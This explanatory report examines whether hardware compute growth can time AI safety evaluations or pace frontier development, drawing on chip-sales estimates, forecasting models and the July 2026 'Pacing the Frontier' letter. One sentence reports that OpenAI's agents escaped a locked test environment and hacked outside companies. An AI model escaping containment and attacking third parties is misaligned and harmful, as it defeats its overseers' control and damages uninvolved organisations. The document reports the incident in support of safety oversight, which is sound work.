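# Hardware compute growth as a timing signal for pacing AI development and safety evaluation

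## What compute growth is and how it is measured

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Because it depends on physical goods such as chips, buildings and electricity, people outside the AI companies can estimate how fast it grows. Some proposals for governing AI use that growth to time safety tests or pace development. A company might have to retest its models after a given rise in compute, or a ceiling on growth might slow the whole field. During a pause in development, governments might use the growth of the world's chip stock to judge how long the pause can last. Each proposal depends on knowing what is growing and how fast.

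### Units and conversions

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model, which involves adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the data. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run with a public estimate is for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3 five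 years earlier, which works out to growth of a little over fourfold a year.

Installed compute is the combined capacity of all AI chips in use at a given time, whatever their owners use them for. This capacity is a speed, in operations per second, rather than an amount of work. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides that chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

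Research compute is the compute used for experiments in search of better methods, rather than for final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. In 2025, the company split its total compute about evenly between inference, which is running finished models for users, and research and development.

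Compute growth is reported as a yearly growth factor, as orders of magnitude (OOMs) gained per year, or as a doubling time. An OOM is a tenfold increase. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year gains log₁₀(g) OOMs per year, and its doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(g), or about 3.6 divided by the OOMs gained per year. For example, a quantity that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year gains 0.40 OOMs per year and doubles every nine months (3.6 / 0.40).

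### Why hardware has no single growth rate

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published a much-quoted analysis, *AI and Compute*. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. Their data ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Growth did not continue at that pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4 to 5 times a year for notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI finds that training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas the rate reported in 2018 would have produced a rise of more than a millionfold.

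Training runs are the last stage of compute growth, and the earlier stages grow at different rates. Designers make each new chip faster, manufacturers sell more chips each quarter, and those sales add to the total stock. A developer then gathers part of that stock at one site and runs it for months. The most recent estimates for new sales are in Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), and those for the stock are in their colleague Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026).

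| Quantity | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Period covered; date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of one chip in leading clusters | 1.6× | 0.20 | 18 months | 2019–2025; April 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 21 months | since 2023; November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of new chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | since 2024; October 2026 | Juniewicz and You |
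| Installed compute (all chips sold to date) | 2.6× | 0.41 | 9 months | mid-2025 to mid-2026; November 2026 | Li |
| Largest single data center | 3.3× | 0.52 | 7 months | since August 2024; June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Largest training runs | 5× | 0.70 | 5 months | since 2020; November 2026 | Epoch AI |

The largest data center in the table's fifth row is currently SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

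New sales of compute and installed compute are easy to confuse because they now grow at almost the same rate, but this has not always been true. Installed compute is the sum of past sales, so it keeps growing quickly for a while after sales growth slows. Sales rose about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that sales in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, while installed compute tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's older average of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 includes the 2023 boom and is too high for the present.

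The starting point can distort a figure even more. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the increase in the world's supply of AI compute since the beginning of 2022 at a thousandfold. Growth of 3.3 times a year over the same period would give an increase of less than two hundredfold. Part of the gap may come from older chips left out of the starting count. Epoch AI's sales records begin in the first quarter of 2022 with about 47,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing a recent total by that first entry gives a multiple in the hundreds because the entry excludes all chips sold earlier.

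Epoch AI estimates chip sales from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, because chip companies do not consistently publish them. Most of its 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. The count includes chips that have been delivered but are not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then; if it takes two, about 12 million were. The count also includes retired chips, but old chips are a small share of a stock growing this fast. Most of these errors affect the estimated total more than the growth rate, since an error of the same proportion each year cancels when one year's figure is divided by another's.

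Growth is less steady over short periods. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Juniewicz and You see some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, shows up in the company's revenue. A timing signal based on these series would be erratic from quarter to quarter but much steadier over about two years.

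The growth rates in the table also depend on the unit chosen. Peak operations per second describe a chip's theoretical maximum, while its speed on real work also depends on memory and the links between chips. Li compared two measures of the same stock over the same year. Peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, while capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold. The second measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each carries 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), attributes the gap to Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak compute. The 4.6-fold figure is calculated, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half of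 the throughput that the calculation assigns to it.

### How the factors multiply into training compute

The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak the software achieves, and the length of the run. For example, a developer might train for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) on 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and achieve 40% of that peak. This run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little below the estimate for Grok 4.

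Modest increases in each factor multiply into a large increase in compute. In the leading clusters that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, which together raised performance about 2.6-fold a year. If the developer in the example raises both at that rate and also trains for twice as long, the next year's run uses about five times as much compute. Epoch AI names the same three sources of growth: more chips in parallel, better chips and longer training. The comparison is only approximate, because the data on clusters and the data on training runs cover different years. Training time also can't keep doubling for long, since four doublings would turn a three-month run into a four-year one.

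Rising spending pays for the other factors in this product, so it is not a further factor but a second way to estimate the total. The cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. The same calculation works for the world's chip supply. The largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and 1.7 × 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the measured growth of new chip sales. Because the two methods are independent, their agreement is some reassurance that the estimates are consistent, although the price data start only in 2023.

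The compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold. Part of the difference comes from longer runs, and part from leading developers taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its compute grew faster than its power use because the chips also improved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of those years, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the compute running worldwide. They can keep gaining share for a few years, but their growth would then have to fall toward that of the chip supply. This is one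 of several reasons forecasters expect a slowdown.

The growth figure for training runs deserves more caution than it usually gets. Its 90% interval is 4- to 6-fold a year, but Epoch AI has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. In September 2026, Epoch's public summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, fourteen months after its release. If the trend had held, the largest run would have grown more than sixfold in that time. Either there have been larger runs without public estimates, which seems likely, or growth has slowed. Outsiders can currently track chip sales better than they can track how developers use the chips.

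Methods improve along with hardware. This algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less compute, or higher performance with the same compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the reduction in compute needed for the same performance at about threefold a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer trains with five times as many FLOP as a year ago and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold.

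### Pacing and the letter of July 2026

Pacing means deliberately moderating how soon developers build AI systems above a given capability. It is broader than a pause because development can continue. The idea gained wide public attention in the summer of 2026. On June 4, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight and called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had led the company to pause its model training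 and that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support joint international work on the technology and oversight needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 signatures the day after publication, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They worried that companies under intense competitive pressure were handing AI research over to AI systems, which would speed it up further.

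The letter asked for the means to slow down, though some coverage treated it as a call to do so. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, stressed that the letter seeks mechanisms for later coordination and no change of pace now. Mowshowitz endorsed the letter and would have gone further. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI soon asked for more. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

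### Three uses of compute growth

The letter's request does not specify a unit for measuring pace. Compute growth is one option. It can serve as an evaluation trigger, a speed limit or a countdown, and each use relies on different rows of the table above.

An evaluation trigger is a preset condition that requires a new round of safety tests. If the condition is a fourfold rise in compute since the last round, a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year would have to test about every ten months. If the rule counts effective compute instead, and that grows fifteenfold a year, the developer would have to test about every six months. The trigger slows development only if the tests go badly. It is calculated from the developer's own records, so it doesn't depend on estimates of the world's chips.

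Under a speed limit, governments would set, or companies would agree on, a maximum rate of compute growth. A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year would allow 58% annual growth. Frontier training compute now grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Under the limit, it would take five years. Someone would have to know what every large developer is doing and decide whether the limit covers single training runs, a company's total stock of chips, or the world's total stock.

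In a countdown, compute growth matters because it makes a pause weaker over time. If governments forbade training runs above a certain size while manufacturers kept selling chips, then at the rates in the table, installed compute would rise nearly sevenfold in two years, and the hardware for a forbidden run would cost less than half as much as at the start. More companies and states could afford to break the rule, and those that obeyed it would have far more hardware when it ended. The growth of training runs, the figure that matters most for a trigger, is of little use here because the pause has stopped the largest runs.

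## The argument for using hardware as a clock

Evaluation triggers, speed limits and countdowns all draw on one line of reasoning:

1. People outside the AI companies can observe the growth of hardware and forecast it.
2. AI systems become more capable as compute grows.
3. Safety researchers and evaluators need notice before more capable systems arrive.
4. Therefore, evaluators and governments can use hardware growth to decide when to act.

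Few people would deny any of the premises outright, but the evidence supports some better than others. Most of the dispute is about the link between chips and AI capability.

### What outsiders can count

Chip sales can be traced through the makers' accounts. Broadcom, for example, shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Data centers are even harder to hide because they occupy land and draw power. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of the data centers it rents. Josh You of Epoch AI used the specifications of Nvidia's servers to convert the figure for the end of 2025 into a number of chips. As a check, he divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar number.

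These methods work less well when a company uses its chips for several purposes and does not publish the split. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but cloud customers and recommendation systems use many of them. For Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, Epoch AI can only give a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Contracts give early evidence of future hardware growth. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems for Anthropic. They will release it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A further $15.2 billion of loans pays for data centers at five named sites. The prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 public share sale lists $900.9 billion of contractual commitments, most of them for computing capacity, equipment and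 infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

Anthropic's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The company has already committed $70.7 billion for the next twelve months, which is most of the roughly $100 billion it would spend if that growth continued, although some of the contracts include termination rights. Its commitments for the rest of the period to 2030 average about $117 billion a year, far below the trend, because Anthropic has not yet signed most of the deals that the trend would require. The contracts therefore make it possible to forecast the company's compute fairly well for a year or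 so, but much less well for 2029.

How far ahead anyone can see also depends on lead time, here the delay between planning an AI project and deploying the result. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with a company's investment in compute.

| What the investment requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
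| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory (a "fab") | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes months. At larger scales, someone has to construct a building and supply it with power. Eventually chipmakers have to expand their factories, using machines that take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, though they say the effect could be half that size.

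Lead times also slow growth, because investors tend to wait and see whether one round of spending pays off before they fund the next. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Edelman and Ho calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 at that pace, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen.

Long lead times help anyone using hardware as a clock because they give advance warning. A new fab takes years to build and is hard to miss. But the warning can be much shorter than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. A developer can also enlarge its next training run without buying anything. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments. It could have made its largest training run several times bigger by postponing some of them, and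 outsiders would have seen no new building or chip order. Edelman and Ho expected developers to shift compute this way. They thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if lead times slowed the growth of the total compute stock.

### Forecasts of a slowdown between 2028 and 2030

A clock based on today's rate of compute growth will become inaccurate if that rate changes. Several forecasters expect growth to slow around the end of the decade, for different reasons.

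One reason to use hardware as a clock is that training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, while the compute available from a one-year run on the same hardware has grown 3.2-fold a year. The second rate is lower because fixing the length removes the gains from longer runs. If both trends continue, they meet in March 2029 (90% interval: February 2028 to November 2030), when the largest runs would last a full year. If developers won't train for longer than that, growth in training compute slows to 3.2-fold a year.

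The leading companies' share of the world's chips is also limited. In an illustration by Josh You, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

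Money could run short sooner. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, Nesov expects that repeating this decade's increase in compute will take until about 2050. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, which Nesov estimates at about 1.4-fold a year.

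Financial news from 2026 is evidence against an early slowdown in compute growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Anthropic announced its $50 billion infrastructure program when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders supplied nearly all of the $50 billion. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's earlier study *AI in 2030*, which argued that growth could continue through the decade and lead to models with a thousand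 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the study.

A lack of money now looks unlikely to slow growth before 2028. The other two limits remain, since training runs can only get so long and two companies cannot use more chips than the world has. Growth will probably slow between 2028 and 2030, but it won't stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding to the stock of chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

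### From compute growth to capability growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a small mathematical model to examine whether AI capability would grow more slowly if compute growth slowed. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

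The first of the model's two equations makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast methods improve when developers spend research compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Both are positive.

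Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More research compute raises this rate, and past progress lowers it because the easier ideas have gone. Suppose research compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up, E^λ outgrows A^β and progress speeds up. If they improve too quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. The rate settles when the two grow equally fast, which happens when

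growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at the current rate of compute growth, algorithmic progress closes half of any gap to its steady state within months. In their model, better algorithms are a product of research compute rather than an independent source of progress, so they arrive more slowly when that compute grows more slowly.

If training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

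growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic and can be read as orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. The symbol ε stands for the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with unchanged methods. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. A constant ε implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

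The paper estimates ε at 0.454 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.60 OOMs, the time horizon grows by 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × 0.60 = 0.53 OOMs a year and doubles about every 6.8 months, close to the seven months in METR's data. If compute only doubles each year, or 0.30 OOMs, the time horizon takes about 13.6 months to double.

About half of this effect comes from the link between algorithms and research compute. Under the same estimates, if growth in training compute halved but algorithms kept improving at their old pace, growth in the time horizon would fall by only about a quarter. Anyone who thinks algorithmic progress doesn't depend on running more experiments would therefore expect a much milder slowdown than the paper does.

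The model also assumes that only research compute limits algorithmic progress. The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so better AI cannot speed up the research that produces the next AI. This rules out software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI methods ever faster without growth in hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins.

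An appendix relaxes the assumption by adding research labor L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The exponent α is the weight of labor relative to compute. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives labor twice the weight of compute, and they assume that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grows much more slowly than compute. They add that a company short of money for chips would probably also hire more slowly, which would bring the figure back toward 50%. But the calculation leaves out AI systems that do research, which are also labor. Their numbers could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year, so the result depends heavily on whether such labor can replace research compute.

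### The test on two model families

If ε is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained in nearly the same way. For Llama, they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. They also inferred time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

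The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. All of them were fitted with a single slope, but each model family had its own starting level on each benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906), although the trend flattened among the largest models.

They suspected that the flattening occurred because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the balance between model size and data was better for some models than for others. To correct for this, they used a standard formula for training efficiency to calculate the least compute that could have produced each model. When they plotted that instead, R² rose to 0.949.

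A straight line across four orders of magnitude is decent evidence that ε is roughly constant, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard it as decisive. The comparison also does not test the second equation, because each family uses fixed methods and so cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on research compute. The claim that a compute slowdown would halve progress assumes that it does.

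*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an informal analysis of models from many developers, got a noisier result. It found that models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about five times as long, with an R² of 0.73. Within the Llama and Qwen families, an ε of 0.454 corresponds to a gain of only 2.8 times. The larger figure includes the effect of better algorithms, which newer models tend to have along with more compute. For instance, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon. In that dataset a model's release date predicted its time horizon better than its training compute did.

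The time-horizon scale has problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to project a constant ε from short tasks to tasks that last weeks.

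### The forecast, and a year of new data

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues needed the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth and a projection of future compute. They estimated OpenAI's research and development compute from 2018 to 2025 using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Over that period, compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate. They projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

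If the old trend had continued, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, but the forecast puts this in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. A version in which ε declines as compute grows, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest, fits those data slightly better and delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

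Nobody can check these delays yet, since the slowdown should not begin until about 2028. But a year of new data shows that compute spending, one of the forecast's inputs, has kept growing rapidly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, and Anthropic now spends more than twenty times as much in a quarter as it did in all of 2023. This is consistent with the forecast of rapid growth for another year or two.

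The fixed ratio between compute and time horizon has held up less well. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record, but every 131 days since 2023. For the ratio to stay constant, compute's doubling time would also have had to fall by a third, raising growth from fourfold a year to eightfold. OpenAI's compute still only roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

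On the faster trend, models may also reach some milestones before the slowdown affects them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, at about 12 hours. Its author had expected the best models to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, just under four doublings from 12. Models would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027 at 131 days per doubling. Even at 196 days, they would do so in early 2028, about when compute growth is forecast to start slowing. Then the four-year delay for one-month tasks would mostly disappear, and the slowdown would affect only tasks that are longer or require higher reliability.

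The starting point for this extrapolation is uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to test the latest models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the dates above by five to eight months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the evidence is stronger for the faster trend than for any single time horizon.

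Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data, released by OpenAI, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. If benchmarks do exaggerate progress, compute growth may give more warning of changes in the workplace than of changes in test scores.

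The most direct evidence against the model comes from METR's study of AI research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Whitfill and colleagues left out that kind of input. More compute still makes models more capable, but a forecaster relying on hardware alone would have expected the models of 2026 to arrive later than they did, which is a worse error for a warning system than expecting them too early.

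### Why safety work needs notice

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simple argument for the third premise. Safety progress takes time, and at each stage of AI development people need enough time to make sure that the systems they build next won't escape human control. Running out of time at any stage could be catastrophic. AI systems can do much of the safety research, which Carlsmith thinks is important because human researchers are too few and too slow. But even automated research takes time, so the pace of development still matters.

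Carlsmith pictures a repeated process rather than a single long pause in which researchers solve the problem for good. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before moving to the next, and regulators would keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks, so any signal they use has to work repeatedly.

Carlsmith also estimates how much safety progress would justify a delay. During a delay, people die whom safe advanced AI might have saved, and humanity faces other dangers. Carlsmith puts an average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year. On those numbers, a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.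 The calculation assumes that everyone complies with the delay and that the delay has no other harmful side effects. The result depends on how much safety research achieves in a year, which chip counts don't measure.

More practically, evaluators need advance notice because long test tasks are slow to prepare. Timing a person on a one-month task takes a month. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones as models improved. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

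Evaluators can't yet hand this work over to AI. As part of the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers are also moving quickly. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it has not released, or about one every month or two. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so an evaluator who starts preparing only when a model is finished may still be at work when the next one arrives.

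### How much warning hardware gives

The three premises are not quite enough to establish the conclusion. The argument also requires hardware to change before the capability does, and early enough for evaluators to prepare. Both conditions usually hold when a new model depends on a new data center. Construction takes one to two years, and even the 122 days xAI needed to build Colossus is longer than METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. An evaluator who follows construction permits, power contracts and chip orders could start building harder tests well before the first training run at the site.

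A developer can improve its methods or divert chips from experiments to training without outsiders seeing any change in hardware. Therefore, although a large increase in compute is a good reason to run new tests, evaluators have little reason to skip them when there hasn't been one. Forecasters expect chip growth to slow around 2028. If evaluators tested less often as a result, they would be relying on the proportional link between compute and capability just when AI systems were doing more of the research.

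Compute can also be monitored and restricted, which is an advantage however well it predicts capability. Frontier AI needs large amounts of it, and the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith regards as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain development. Restrictions on algorithmic research, by contrast, are difficult to verify. Governments may therefore prefer to use compute, which they can check and enforce, even if a measure they had to take on trust would be more accurate.

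## The objection that better algorithms break the link

A developer that buys no new chips can still train a better model than last year's if its methods have improved. Capability depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and a hardware clock reads only the first of these. It therefore runs slow. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the growth rates add:

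growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If methods also become three times as efficient each year, they add 0.48 OOMs, and effective compute grows by 1.18 OOMs a year. Training compute then accounts for about 60% of that growth, measured in OOMs. After three years at these rates, training compute has risen 125-fold and effective compute nearly 3,400-fold.

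A steady error is easy to correct, here by multiplying the clock's reading by 1.7. That correction would keep working if algorithms improved in fixed proportion to compute, as they do in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. But if efficiency gains sped up from threefold to tenfold a year, effective compute would grow by 1.70 OOMs a year while the clock still registered 0.70. The chip data would not show the change, and evaluators would get the least notice when models were improving fastest. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how fast methods improve and how much that rate varies.

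### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Most estimates start from a list of existing models, with each model's release date, training compute and a measure of its capability. Researchers can then pick a level of capability, find the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Alternatively, they can assume a formula that links compute, date and capability and fit it to all the models at once.

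Both methods have little data to work with. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that rate would imply that methods become 5¹², or more than 200 million, times as efficient.

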